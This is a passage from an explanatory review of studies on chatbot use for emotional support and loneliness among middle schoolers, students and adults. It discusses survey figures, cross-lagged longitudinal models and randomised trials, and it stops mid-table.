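In most of these surveys, seeking comfort from a chatbot becomes more common with age. In RAND's sample, 10 percent of respondents aged 12 to 14 (23 of 229) had asked for mental health advice, compared with 19 percent of those aged 15 to 17. In Common Sense Media's census, 29 percent of AI users aged 9 to 12 had discussed their feelings or problems with AI, compared with 39 percent of those aged 13 to 15 and 48 percent of those aged 16 and 17. The Ontario study also found a rise with age. Use may level off in adulthood, since Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026) reports a rate for young adults close to RAND's.

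By contrast, Myers and colleagues found that pupils in grades 6 to 8 at the eight campuses they surveyed used AI for social and emotional support more often than pupils in grades 9 to 12. The younger pupils also had a more positive view of AI as a wellness tool, which could make them more willing to use it for support, or just more willing to admit it. Older pupils may find it embarrassing to say that a chatbot cheered them up.

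The survey covered so few schools that one unusual school could have produced the difference, and almost half of the eligible pupils didn't take part. Many other surveys suggest the opposite, so this result is not enough to conclude that eleven-year-olds generally rely on chatbots more than older teenagers do.

But the preprint may have measured a different kind of use. RAND asked about advice in low moments, while the preprint's "social and emotional support" could include chatting because nobody else is around. Among the preprint's respondents, 49.5 percent used AI for social and emotional support, but only 21 percent had shared mental health concerns with it and about 13 percent had used it to improve their mental health. Younger children may want company from a chatbot, while older ones want advice. Maheux's phone records partly fit this, since role-play was more common among the younger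 children.

### Where UNC's one in five belongs

RAND's estimate of 10 percent for ages 12 to 14 has a margin of error of about four points, even before accounting for the weighting. Common Sense Media's figures, converted to shares of all children, are about 23 percent at ages 9 to 12 and 35 percent at 13 to 15. UNC's 20 percent falls between RAND's estimate and both of Common Sense Media's.

This agreement is loose, since the surveys would fit a figure of 15 or 25 percent about as well. Still, they make it hard to dismiss UNC's figure as a result of unusual sampling, and they don't support the idea that most middle schoolers have a chatbot friend.

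Few children turn to chatbots before people. When Common Sense Media asked whom they would talk to first about their feelings or personal problems, 56 percent chose a trusted adult, 32 percent a friend and 5 percent a chatbot. But a quarter of those who had discussed such things with AI said it sometimes seemed to understand them better than most people do.

Chatterjee mentions a forthcoming study of middle schoolers in one state by Maheux and her UNC colleagues. This is probably the survey reported in September. If so, one in five is an estimate for a single state, and the researchers separately examined pupils who use chatbots for companionship.

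### Which uses go with worse mental health

Chatterjee's article covers surveys by Common Sense Media and the Jed Foundation, and the finding about mental health comes from the Jed Foundation's. Pupils who used AI when they were in emotional distress tended to report worse mental health and well-being, and more of them reported a history of suicidal thoughts or attempts.

Kayla Anderson, who led the research, told NPR that the data don't show whether AI contributes to poor mental health or whether distressed pupils are more likely to use it. As in the Ontario study, the question makes some link almost inevitable. The history of suicidal thoughts and attempts also makes it harder to blame chatbots, because some of those episodes may have happened before the pupil ever used one.

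The sample came from 21 schools and school districts that had enrolled with the foundation, so the pupils may not be typical. NPR's figures also vary. Chatterjee's article reports that nearly two-thirds use chatbots both for schoolwork and for company or in difficult moments, while the summary of the radio report, Chatterjee (2026), *Most tweens and teens use AI for schoolwork and emotional support*, puts what seems to be the same figure at four out of five teens.

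Eleven days after the NPR article, Education Week published an interview about a study with the same result (Langreo, 2026, *Students Who Turn to AI for Emotional Support Report Worse Mental Health*). The study is very probably the Jed Foundation's, because the headline closely matches Anderson's description of the findings and the foundation had said in the summer that it expected to release them in the fall. The two articles should count as one study, though a reader could easily take them for two.

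### Feeling like a burden

A survey by the Rithm Project, the organisation where Lee works, challenges the assumption that loneliness is what draws young people into heavy reliance on chatbots. The researchers questioned 2,383 Americans aged 13 to 24 and published the results in March 2026. They sorted respondents into four groups, according to The 74's *Young people turn to AI to be ‘their real, unfiltered selves’*:

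| Main way of using AI | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Rarely or never | 28% |
| As a practical tool, such as for homework | 39% |
| For personal and relational support, such as venting or advice | 18% |
| With AI characters, in a more intimate, companion-like way | 15% |

Hopelab's *Six Reasons Young People Told Us They Go to AI* (2026) compares Rithm's 18 percent with Pew's 12 percent and describes both as shares of teenagers. But Rithm's respondents included people as old as 24, and the 18 percent leaves out people who talk to AI characters. Adding them would bring the total to 33 percent.

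Kashyap Rajesh, a Cornell student who consulted on the report, told The 74 that dependent chatbot use was more common among young people who felt they were a burden to others, couldn't be their real selves or had no one to turn to. He said loneliness barely predicted it, and neither did the number of friends they had, the size of their social circle, how busy they were or whether they had family nearby.

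One respondent, a 24-year-old man, stopped using AI but went back to it after realising that people were tired of hearing him complain about the same thing.

The researchers saw a similar difference between two groups who used AI for emotional support, both of whom said they had lots of friends. "Social Processors" treated AI as one source of help among several, while "Private Processors" used it in place of people because they felt unable to take their problems to those around them. Because Private Processors have friends, a teacher who looked only for pupils sitting alone at lunch would miss them. Freeland Fisher reports in *What we miss when we're missing relationship data* that they were more than twice as likely as Social Processors to feel an urge to use AI more and more.

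In the survey by Surgo Health and its partners, many young people also described using AI because it felt easier than talking to people and helped them avoid burdening others. This makes the motive credible, but it doesn't show that chatbot users feel like a burden more often than everyone else.

Feeling like a burden is very common. In Rithm's survey, 57 percent of young people from low-income households and 42 percent of those from high-income households felt this way. Freeland Fisher, who advised on the study, describes respondents who used AI only for information and tasks. About half of them, the "Brave Faces", felt less connected to other people and were more than twice as likely as the other half to feel like a burden. Plenty of young people evidently feel this way without turning to a chatbot for comfort. Using the feeling as a warning sign of dependence on AI would flag about half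 of all young people, most of whom probably aren't dependent.

### How the finding fits with the link to loneliness

Several surveys of similar or larger size do find that chatbot users are lonelier. UNC found this among middle schoolers who used AI more heavily, Gallup among users of AI companions, and the Ontario researchers among those who used chatbots for emotional purposes. In Common Sense Media's census, 54 percent of daily AI users felt lonely at least some of the time, compared with 33 percent of children who used AI less than monthly or never. Among children who used AI, 45 percent of the lonelier ones had discussed their feelings with it, compared with 31 percent of the others. The figures were 48 percent for children who found it hard to make friends and 31 percent for those who didn't.

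Most of these figures measure any use of chatbots, whereas Rajesh was describing dependence. Loneliness might lead a child to try a chatbot without affecting whether she comes to rely on it. But one result in the census comes closer to measuring dependence. Among children who were often lonely, 14 percent would choose a chatbot first to discuss their feelings, compared with 7 percent of those who were sometimes lonely and 3 percent of those who hardly ever were. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that loneliness barely matters, although six in seven of the children who were often lonely would not choose a chatbot first.

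A statistical explanation may reconcile the two. Loneliness and feeling like a burden overlap, and when researchers put both into one model, the weaker predictor's coefficient can shrink to almost nothing. If dependence correlated at 0.20 with loneliness and at 0.35 with feeling like a burden, and the two feelings correlated at 0.55 with each other, the coefficient for loneliness would be (0.20 − 0.35 × 0.55) ÷ (1 − 0.55²), or about 0.01, while the coefficient for feeling like a burden would be about 0.34. Loneliness would then "barely predict" dependence, even though lonely people were more likely to be dependent. Rajesh gave no coefficients and didn't say whether the researchers considered the feelings together or one at a time.

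Income could also have hidden part of the link between loneliness and dependence. In Rithm's survey, 21 percent of young people from low-income households were lonely often or all the time, compared with 6 percent of those from high-income households, yet the low-income group was only about a third as likely to engage with AI. If lonely people in each income group were twice as likely as others to be dependent, but dependence were a third as common in the low-income group, then in a sample split equally between the groups, lonely people would be only 1.4 times as likely as others to be dependent. The same calculation for feeling like a burden gives 1.7, because that feeling differs less by income. Two equally strong links would therefore look unequal unless the researchers adjusted for income.

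Several teams found a link between loneliness and chatbot use with different questions and samples, so their surveys deserve more weight than Rithm's on whether lonely children use chatbots more. Rithm's survey is more useful on why some users come to depend on chatbots. Feeling that there is no one to turn to is close to loneliness, so Rithm's finding may indicate which part of loneliness matters rather than rule loneliness out. Similarly, the Ontario pupils who used chatbots for emotional support tended to doubt that they mattered to other people.

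In this version of the compensation explanation, the child may have plenty of friends but still feel unable to ask them for anything. Chatbot use could also come first. After months of confiding in a chatbot that never gets tired of him, a boy may start to notice how quickly his friends do and conclude that he is a burden.

Either could lead to displacement, even if he sees his friends as often as before. Freeland Fisher told The 74 that "burdening one another is building reciprocity". If a girl takes every worry to a chatbot, her best friend loses the chance to help, and may feel less able to ask for help in return.

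## Studies that follow the same people over time

Surveying the same children twice helps to show whether loneliness or chatbot use came first. But the loneliest children in autumn are usually still among the loneliest in spring. If heavy chatbot users were already lonelier in autumn, they will probably be lonelier in spring too, even if chatbots have no effect on them.

### The cross-lagged model

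Researchers usually deal with this problem by fitting a cross-lagged model, which predicts each later score from both of the earlier ones. With one survey in autumn and another in spring, it consists of two equations:

Spring loneliness = *a* × autumn loneliness + *b* × autumn chatbot use + error

Spring chatbot use = *c* × autumn chatbot use + *d* × autumn loneliness + error

Every score is a number of standard deviations above or below the average, so questionnaire points and hours of use can be compared. The error term covers everything else that affects the later score, such as a new friend or a bad week.

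The coefficients *a* and *c* measure stability, or how much of the autumn difference between children in loneliness or chatbot use remains in spring. The other two, *b* and *d*, are the cross-lagged coefficients. If two children were equally lonely in autumn but one used chatbots one standard deviation more, the model predicts that the heavier user will be lonelier by *b* standard deviations in spring. Similarly, *d* is the predicted difference in spring chatbot use between two children who used chatbots equally in autumn but differed by one standard deviation in loneliness. The displacement explanation predicts a positive *b*, and the compensation explanation predicts a positive *d*.

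Suppose that *a* is 0.60, *b* is 0.05, *c* is 0.50 and *d* is 0.15. Scores on the three-question loneliness scale average 5, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. Chatbot use averages 2 hours a week, with a standard deviation of 2 hours. A girl who scored 6.5 in autumn and used a chatbot for 2 hours a week was one standard deviation lonelier than average. Her predicted spring score is 5.9, and her predicted chatbot use is 2.3 hours a week, 18 minutes more than average. A boy who scored 5 in autumn but used a chatbot for 4 hours a week has a predicted spring score of about 5.1, barely above average.

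A simple correlation would look more worrying. If loneliness and chatbot use correlated at 0.30 in autumn, autumn chatbot use would correlate with spring loneliness at 0.60 × 0.30 + 0.05, or 0.23. Of this, 0.18 would arise only because heavy users were already lonelier in autumn.

Cross-lagged coefficients tend to be small because earlier loneliness accounts for much of later loneliness. *AI Technology panic* (Huang, Lai and colleagues, 2024) classifies coefficients of 0.03 to 0.07 as small, 0.07 to 0.12 as medium and above 0.12 as large.

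### Lasting differences and changes within a person

Some children are consistently lonelier than their classmates, and some consistently use chatbots more. If these tend to be the same children, perhaps because they are unhappy at home, the model can produce convincing evidence that loneliness or chatbot use affects the other when neither does. This happens because one autumn questionnaire measures a child's usual loneliness imperfectly, since she may have filled it in during an unusually good week. Her chatbot use then gives more information about her usual loneliness, which helps predict her spring score.

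The resulting error can be large. Suppose that autumn and spring loneliness correlate at 0.60, as do autumn and spring chatbot use, and that loneliness and chatbot use correlate at 0.30 both within and across seasons. Lasting differences between children could produce all of these correlations. The model would still give (0.30 − 0.30 × 0.60) ÷ (1 − 0.30²), or about 0.13, for both *b* and *d*. Both effects would be large by the benchmarks that Huang and colleagues use.

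A parent deciding whether to limit a boy's chatbot use wants to know whether he will become lonelier than he normally is if he uses a chatbot more than he normally does. Researchers can address this with a random-intercept cross-lagged model, which estimates a long-run average for each child and applies the two equations to departures from that average. If a boy who usually scores 7 for loneliness scores 8, and a girl who usually scores 4 scores 5, both count as one point lonelier than usual.

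This version needs at least three surveys, since two are not enough to separate a child's usual level from a temporary change. It is practical at middle-school age. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Co-Occurrence and Time-Specific Within-Person Associations Among Depressive Symptoms*, applied it to three rounds of data from 1,062 pupils in Guangzhou, most of them aged 11 to 16. However, they studied problematic internet use rather than chatbots.

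Even the random-intercept model can't rule out a common cause that changes over time, such as new bullying. Randomised trials can rule out such causes. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in which ChatGPT users became less lonely after two weeks without AI assistants.

### Adults followed for a year

Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn surveyed adults four times, at four-month intervals, for *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* Hedrih (2026) reports in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* that half of the 2,149 participants lived in the United Kingdom and the rest in the United States, Canada and Australia. Their average age was 40. Only 979 completed all four surveys, and about a third completed one or two.

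In each survey, 26 to 30 percent of participants said they had used a chatbot socially in the past four months. Social use included asking for advice on life decisions, so a man who asked ChatGPT whether to take a job in another city would count as a social user, as would someone who talked to Replika every night.

People who felt more emotionally isolated tended to use chatbots more four months later, and people who used chatbots more tended to feel more isolated after the same interval. Both *b* and *d* in the model were above zero, which is consistent with a vicious circle.

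How much this matters depends on the size of the coefficients, and the abstract gives only their direction. With the invented coefficients above, a girl who became one standard deviation lonelier would use chatbots 0.15 standard deviations more, which would then add 0.15 × 0.05, or less than 0.01 standard deviations, to her loneliness. That is about a hundredth of a point on the three-question scale, so the vicious circle could exist but be too weak for anyone to notice.

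On their broader measure of social connection, Folk and Dunn found only that people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more. Dunn explains in the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips* that feelings of isolation change more easily than a person's settled view of their social life, so she would expect any effect of chatbot use to appear there. This is reasonable, since a very stable score leaves little change for chatbot use to predict. But a passing mood can also more easily sway answers to a single question about isolation. Chatbot use predicted later isolation only on that question, so this finding deserves less confidence than the finding that loneliness predicted later chatbot use, which appeared on both measures.

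Folk and Dunn also asked about major life events, which might have both weakened social connection and increased chatbot use. Hedrih reports that breakups tended to be followed by weaker social connection but not by more chatbot use. Breakups are therefore unlikely to explain the link. An unhappy marriage or a long illness could still explain it, because questions about events may miss problems that have no specific date.

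Surveys four months apart would also miss any brief relief. Someone might feel better for an hour after each chatbot conversation and still be lonelier by the next survey. Folk and Dunn urge caution about all of these results because their analyses were exploratory.

### Chinese students followed for a semester

*Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students*, by Jiangnan Hu of Yingtan Vocational and Technical College, measured how supported students felt when using chatbots rather than how much they used them. Hu used 20 statements, such as "When using AI chat tools, I feel cared for". A student who spent two hours a day having a chatbot fix her essays could therefore score low.

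Hu surveyed students at four vocational colleges in Jiangxi and Guangdong three times in one semester, about eight weeks apart. The main analysis covers 1,200 of them, with an average age of 19. All had used a chatbot in the three months before the study, and on average they reported using one for 38.5 minutes a day.

| Earlier score | Later score | First to second survey | Second to third survey |
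|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot support | Loneliness | −0.04 (not significant) | −0.17 |
| Chatbot support | Social anxiety | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Social anxiety | Loneliness | 0.20 | 0.23 |

Students who felt more supported by chatbots at the second survey were less lonely at the third than their earlier answers would predict. But they were also more socially anxious, and socially anxious students tended to become lonelier, so chatbot support also indirectly predicted more loneliness.

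The direct link, where it appeared, was stronger than the route through anxiety. Students who scored one standard deviation higher for chatbot support at the second survey were predicted to score 0.9 points lower for loneliness at the third, on a scale from 8 to 32. The route through anxiety took two intervals and had a coefficient of only 0.038, or about 0.2 points. However, the link with anxiety was much the same in both halves of the semester, while the direct link with loneliness was significant only in the second half. The direct link's coefficient was −0.09 when Hu adjusted for demographic differences and −0.17 in the full model, which also adjusted for depressive symptoms and support from other people.

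Hu also found that the benefit depended on how well supported students felt by family and friends. The coefficient linking chatbot support with later loneliness was −0.29 among students who felt well supported and −0.02, which is indistinguishable from zero, among those who felt poorly supported. The link with later social anxiety was stronger among poorly supported students, with Hu's figures implying coefficients of roughly 0.24 for them and 0.08 for well-supported students. These results fit poorly with the hopeful version of the compensation explanation, in which chatbots make up for missing company, because the students with the least support from people seem to have gained nothing.

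These numbers warrant caution for several reasons. Hu tried the random-intercept model, but it did not reach a stable solution, so the results may reflect lasting differences between students. A student who is always shy may always find chatbots comforting, and the invented example above shows that such a pattern can produce a coefficient of 0.13 without any effect. Hu recruited whole classes but had no record of which class each student was in, so the results probably look more certain than they are. The main tables also omit the coefficients from loneliness and anxiety to later chatbot support, so they can't show whether anxious students were turning to chatbots.

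The depression scores also seem inconsistent. The average and spread barely changed between the second and third surveys (the averages were 12.39 and 12.45 out of 27), yet the share of students at or above the cut-off of 10 reportedly rose from 55 to 73 percent. Even 55 percent would make this an unusually distressed group.

Hu did not measure how often students saw other people. The link between chatbot support and later anxiety fits the social-skills argument, but it doesn't show that anyone missed practice with friends.

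### Chinese adolescents before ChatGPT

The study by Huang and colleagues is the oldest, and its participants are the closest in age to middle schoolers. Nagata and colleagues call longitudinal evidence among adolescents "especially limited", and this is the only such study they describe in their discussion of depression and anxiety. They write that "across studies" symptoms predict AI use more consistently than AI use predicts symptoms, but they cite only this study for that claim.

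Huang and colleagues surveyed 3,843 Chinese pupils in the spring and autumn semesters of 2022. The average age was 13.2, but many pupils were too young or too old for an American middle school. About a quarter of the pupils in the first survey did not take part in the second.

The researchers measured dependence on AI with five statements adapted from smartphone addiction questionnaires, including "I feel anxious and upset when I cannot use artificial intelligence". Pupils who were more depressed in spring were more dependent on AI in autumn (coefficient 0.104), as were those who were more anxious (0.078). Dependence on AI did not significantly predict later depression or anxiety (both 0.018). Judging from the reported *p*-values, any effect of dependence on either was probably no larger than about 0.045, less than half the coefficient from depression to dependence.

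Unequal coefficients can also arise when one score is more stable than the other, so this result is not clear support for the compensation explanation. Suppose that depression scores correlate at 0.70 from one survey to the next, dependence scores correlate at only 0.20, and depression correlates with dependence at 0.15 both within and across surveys. The model would give a coefficient of 0.12 from depression to later dependence and 0.05 in the other direction, even if neither affected the other. Huang and colleagues had only two surveys, so they could not use the random-intercept model to check.

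The pupils' motives provide some further support. Depressed pupils became more likely to use AI to escape from their problems or avoid being alone, and pupils with these motives became more dependent on it. Depression did not lead to dependence through using AI for entertainment or to look things up. This is the pattern we would expect if pupils were using AI to cope with distress. But the routes through escape and avoiding being alone were very weak, with coefficients of 0.008 and 0.005, and together account for at most about an eighth of the link between depression and later dependence.

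Huang and colleagues conclude that panic about AI dependence is unnecessary for now and suggest that AI may help relieve adolescents' emotional problems. Their conclusion was fair for the technology of the time, but their data do not support the suggestion. If dependence on AI had relieved depression, the coefficient for AI dependence should have been negative.

*Exploring the dynamic interactions between internet addiction, anxiety, and loneliness in adolescents* also used two surveys and a similar model, but found the opposite result: internet addiction predicted later anxiety and loneliness. The method can therefore detect a link from technology to later distress. Perhaps the AI of 2022 was less harmful, or too few pupils used it heavily for any harm to show.

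Dependence scales can also measure something other than unhealthy attachment. *Perceived artificial intelligence dependence and anxiety symptoms among university students* describes a three-wave study in which more dependent students were less inclined to avoid unpleasant thoughts and feelings, which was associated with less anxiety. One suggested explanation is that some students with high dependence scores are using AI to work hard on their courses.

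The biggest difficulty is what "AI" meant to the pupils. Huang and colleagues counted service robots and voice assistants such as Siri as AI. ChatGPT did not come out until the end of November 2022, so for most pupils AI probably meant a voice assistant that could play a song or set an alarm. The definition that Huang and colleagues say pupils read can't be the exact wording they saw in spring 2022, because it mentions ChatGPT and ERNIE Bot, a Chinese chatbot released in 2023.

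### Applying the results to middle schoolers

No published study seems to have followed chatbot use and loneliness among 10- to 14-year-olds since ChatGPT's release. Existing findings cover either older people using modern chatbots or children of about that age using older technology.

One difference is the amount of use. Hu's students reported 38.5 minutes a day, about 16 times the average among the children who used AI apps in Maheux's phone records. The typical child in those records used them for seconds a day. Self-reports and phone records don't match exactly, but no plausible error would explain a difference that large. A result from students who talk to chatbots daily may apply to the heaviest users in a middle school but hardly at all to their classmates.

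Age could make the effects either stronger or weaker. Dunn's explanation for the adult results relies on people having a settled view of their social lives. A twelve-year-old's view is probably much less settled, so chatbot use might affect her broader sense of connection in a way it did not for 40-year-olds. But she also has to spend most of the day at school with other children, which may limit how much of her time with other people a chatbot can replace. An adult who lives alone and works from home can go days without seeing anyone.

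Children's friendships can also change faster than adults'. A girl might fall out with her best friend in October, spend three weeks talking to a chatbot and have a new group of friends by Christmas. Surveys in September and January would miss all of it. Frequent short questionnaires would suit middle schoolers better than the four-month intervals Folk and Dunn used, especially if any harm or relief fades within weeks.

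The finding most likely to apply to middle schoolers is that distress comes before greater use. Folk and Dunn found this on both of their measures, and Huang found it among much younger pupils, despite differences in country, technology and questionnaire. The evidence that chatbot use leads to more loneliness is weaker, since it comes from adults and from one question about isolation. Huang's study offers little reassurance on this point, because it did not measure loneliness and a voice assistant in 2022 was a poor substitute for a friend.

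## What experiments with chatbots have found

Surveys leave open the possibility that something else causes both chatbot use and loneliness. Experiments could rule this out, but no published one seems to have given chatbots to children under 18, or taken them away, for weeks at a time. The experiment with participants closest to middle school age tested which kind of chatbot children like. The trials that measured loneliness over several weeks studied adults, including first-year university students.

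### A friendly chatbot and a frank one

In *I am here for you*, Kim, Xie and Yang (2025) registered their hypotheses and then recruited 284 American parents online, each with a child aged 11 to 15. The parent and the child each read two conversations in which a student complains to a chatbot about being ignored in a group project. In one, the chatbot talks like a friend. It tells the student that it cares and says, "I've got your back no matter what happens." In the other, it mentions that AI doesn't experience feelings and describes what students in general go through. Both chatbots encourage the student to speak to the group, and the conversations are almost the same length (175 and 179 words).

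The children rated each chatbot from 1 to 5.

| Quality | Friend-like chatbot | Transparent chatbot | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotionally close | 3.62 | 2.83 | 0.79 |
| Human-like | 4.03 | 3.30 | 0.73 |
| Likeable | 4.38 | 3.77 | 0.61 |
| Helpful | 4.29 | 3.88 | 0.41 |
| Trustworthy | 3.95 | 3.64 | 0.31 |

Kim and colleagues conclude that the children found the two chatbots similarly helpful, because the difference in helpfulness was not statistically significant. This conclusion is doubtful. The difference in helpfulness was larger than the difference in trust, which was significant, and a simple comparison of average helpfulness would also show a significant difference. The non-significant result seems to depend on the adjustments in their statistical model.

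Of the 253 children who preferred one chatbot or liked both equally, 67 percent preferred the friend-like chatbot, 14 percent preferred the transparent one and 19 percent had no favourite. Another 27 didn't want to chat with either, and four were unsure. Parents were more cautious, but among those who preferred one chatbot or liked both equally, 53 percent chose the friend-like one for their child and 29 percent chose the transparent one.

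The researchers randomised only the order of the conversations, so that neither chatbot always had the advantage of coming first. Because every child read both, differences between children can't explain the ratings. But the wording might, because the conversations differ in more than friendliness. Only the transparent chatbot gives the classmates' side of the story, suggesting that groups sometimes overlook good ideas unintentionally. Some children may have marked it down for that rather than for admitting that it had no feelings. If so, the result has some bearing on the social-skills argument that agreeable chatbots deprive children of practice in seeing another point of view.

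The findings about distress are only correlations, because the researchers measured children's anxiety and family relationships but did not manipulate them. Children who preferred the friend-like chatbot averaged 46.6 for family relationships, compared with 51.9 for those who preferred the transparent one, on a scale where 50 is average and the standard deviation is 10. They also had more stress (55.8 against 51.6) and more anxiety (51.3 against 44.9). Their peer relationships were poorer than those of children who liked both chatbots equally, but not significantly poorer than those of children who preferred the transparent one. Parents rated both kinds of relationship.

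This fits the compensation explanation, but only about 35 children preferred the transparent chatbot, and their anxiety was half a standard deviation below average. The children who preferred the friend-like chatbot had close to average anxiety, so it would be just as accurate to say that unusually calm children preferred the transparent one. The three groups also didn't differ clearly in social isolation, the measure closest to loneliness, or in depressive symptoms.

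The children read these conversations but didn't take part in them. A child who had just typed out her own bad day might respond much more strongly to a chatbot that claimed to care, or might find the claim insincere after a few evenings. Kim and colleagues also didn't test whether the children would use their preferred chatbot more, or whether they would see less of their friends if they did.

### Four weeks of daily conversations

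For *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) had 981 adults use ChatGPT for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined a mode (text, neutral voice or more expressive voice) with a type of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended). At the start and end, they measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use of it.

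On average, participants were less lonely at the end of the experiment. This is weak evidence that chatbots help, because every group used one. Loneliness might have fallen anyway because of the time of year, and people who join a study during a lonely spell often feel better a month later whatever they do.

The results for the assigned groups changed between versions of the paper. In the March 2025 version, Fang and colleagues reported that, at average levels of use, personal conversations left people lonelier but less dependent on the chatbot, and that text had worse results than voice. In the revised abstract, they report no significant effects of any assigned condition, so the earlier differences shouldn't guide anyone's choice of chatbot.

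People who used the chatbot more ended the month lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable than others who had started with similar scores. This is still a correlation, because the researchers randomly assigned the voice and the topic but not how long people chatted.

Adjusting for loneliness at the start doesn't solve this problem, because participants' lives change during the month. In a hypothetical group of 100 participants, 20 fall out with a close friend in the second week and become half a point lonelier on the four-point scale. Twelve of the 20 become heavy users, as do 16 of the other 80, whose loneliness doesn't change. The 28 heavy users would end up 0.21 points lonelier on average, and everyone else 0.06 points lonelier, even if the chatbot had no effect.

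Participants randomly assigned a voice chatbot chose to spend more time with it than those assigned a text chatbot. If the extra time caused loneliness, the voice groups should have become lonelier than the text group, but the revised analysis detected no such difference. This is weak evidence against the idea that heavy use causes loneliness, because the extra time may have been too short to matter, or a pleasant voice may have offset the harm.

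### Brief relief and lasting loneliness

The most encouraging experiments are in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024). According to Knowledge at Wharton, people felt less lonely after a 15-minute conversation with a friendly, empathetic chatbot, by about as much as after talking to another person. A helpful chatbot without the empathy had a small effect and a deliberately useless one had none, so merely typing to a machine for 15 minutes can't explain the relief. In another experiment, participants who talked to the friendly chatbot every day for a week also reported feeling less lonely.

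Ruo-Ning Li of the University of British Columbia worked with Folk and Dunn, who ran the year-long survey of adults, to test whether such relief builds up over time. The team randomly assigned 296 first-semester students to one of three daily activities for two weeks: texting another first-semester student chosen at random, chatting with a supportive AI "friend", or writing a one-sentence journal entry (UBC News, *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*, 2026). Loneliness fell by around 9 percent among those who texted a student and by around 2 percent in each of the other groups, according to The Star's *Lonely?* (2026). For someone who scored 5 on the three-question loneliness scale, a 9 percent fall would be a little under half a point.

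These results are compatible with those of De Freitas and colleagues. Li told 404 Media that people do report feeling better when researchers ask them right after a chatbot conversation. The relief may wear off before the next survey.

Of the participants in all the trials, these students are the closest to middle schoolers, and many had recently left their old friends behind, as some sixth-graders do. The chatbot did not seem to make them lonelier. But students would be worse off if they spent an evening with it instead of texting another student. Li and colleagues didn't test whether chatbots replace those conversations, because they provided the student to text, whom a lonely first-year would ordinarily have to find.

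Li suspects that chatbots help less because they never let people give something back. Freeland Fisher's remark about burdens and reciprocity is consistent with this idea, but neither the trial nor the survey tested it directly.

With about 100 students in each group, Li's team could easily have missed a difference of a quarter of a standard deviation between the chatbot and the journal. A trial summarised in the review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) has the same problem. Its 183 participants either chatted with an AI companion or played word games every day for three weeks, and the companion had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships. These results make a large effect in either direction unlikely, but they don't rule out a modest one.

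A much larger trial did find harm. In *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) asked a random half of their French adult participants to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while the other half carried on as usual. The first group became lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed in mood, and ate dinner alone more often. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that the trial had 12,365 participants and that the first group also spent less time with friends and family in person.

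Dinners eaten alone support the displacement explanation more directly than loneliness scores can. However, a sample this large can detect a difference as small as about 0.035 standard deviations, or a twentieth of a point on the three-question scale, so "lonelier" could mean much lonelier or only slightly lonelier.

Talking about oneself every day may also have caused some of the harm. Fréget told Fortune that some AI conversations might reinforce grievances or prolong rumination, leaving people less inclined to go out or call somebody. Because the comparison group had no daily task, the trial can't separate the effect of the AI from the effect of dwelling on personal matters. Li's journal writers didn't become lonelier, but they wrote only one sentence a day.

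Another difficulty is that many of the French participants may not have wanted to confide in a chatbot. A twelve-year-old like Madelyn, who chooses to, might get more comfort from it than someone following instructions, or might find it harder to stop.

### Two weeks without AI

Zhao and colleagues avoided that difficulty by taking AI away from people who already used it. They recruited 625 American adults who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and randomly assigned them to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and checked whether participants had sent ChatGPT any messages, including from their phones.

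Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group, or about 0.15 points on the three-question scale. If one person were picked at random from each group, the one who gave up AI for longer would be less lonely about 53 times in 100. Two weeks after the break ended, the difference was 0.16 standard deviations among the 442 people who answered a follow-up survey. The longer break had no significant effect on mood or general well-being.

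Participants in the two-week group also saw people in person more often and felt better supported. Their time spent socialising did not rise significantly more overall, but the gap between the groups widened over the fortnight, which is the order of events expected if displacement is occurring.

The kind of displacement is surprising, because 84 percent of participants used ChatGPT most often for productivity rather than company. Some said they had asked relatives for recipes or brainstormed with colleagues instead, which resembles the homework example from Ha and colleagues' research. But only about 8 percent of the two-week group's written answers mentioned turning to people for something they would have asked AI, while 42 percent reported little or no change in their social lives.

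People who spent more time on AI each day did not benefit more from the break, as they should have if lost hours were the main problem. Perhaps each question someone asks a chatbot takes away a small chance of talking to another person, however few minutes it takes. People who had held ChatGPT accounts for longer did benefit more, but the researchers couldn't randomly assign account age, and early adopters may differ from other people in many ways.

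Dropouts could have exaggerated the effect. About 26 percent of the one-day group had left by the final survey, compared with 14 percent of the two-week group. If the extra people who left the one-day group had been about 0.7 standard deviations less lonely than those who stayed, that alone would explain the 0.10 difference. A gap that large seems unlikely, and the result held when Zhao and colleagues adjusted for dropouts, but a smaller gap could still explain part of the difference.

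The participants had also agreed to give up AI for $40 a week, which people who felt attached to a chatbot might have refused to do. The minimum of 15 minutes a day would exclude nearly all the children in Maheux's phone records.

### A trial for middle schoolers

The displacement explanation could be tested by a similar trial with children who already talk to a chatbot for company at least once a week. Including every pupil would make the effect hard to detect. If giving up chatbots made the 5 percent of pupils who use them most half a standard deviation less lonely and did nothing for the rest, the average change would be only 0.025 standard deviations, and researchers would need about 25,000 children in each group to have a good chance of detecting it.

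Researchers would randomly assign some of the regular users to give up chatbots for eight weeks. The others would give them up for one day, as in Zhao's trial, so that everyone had agreed to the same kind of request. Eight weeks would fit into a school term and allow time for the slow change in social life that Zhao and colleagues saw. Researchers would have to block general-purpose chatbots as well as companion apps. A third group could keep a version that helped with homework but did not make conversation, which would show whether the friendship or the homework help was taking the place of other children.

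Researchers would need to measure time with friends as well as loneliness, preferably through short weekly questionnaires. Classmates could report whom they spent time with, since a child who knows the trial's purpose might exaggerate. Together, the results would help to distinguish between the explanations.

| Change among children who give up chatbots, compared with the others | What it would suggest |
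|---|---|
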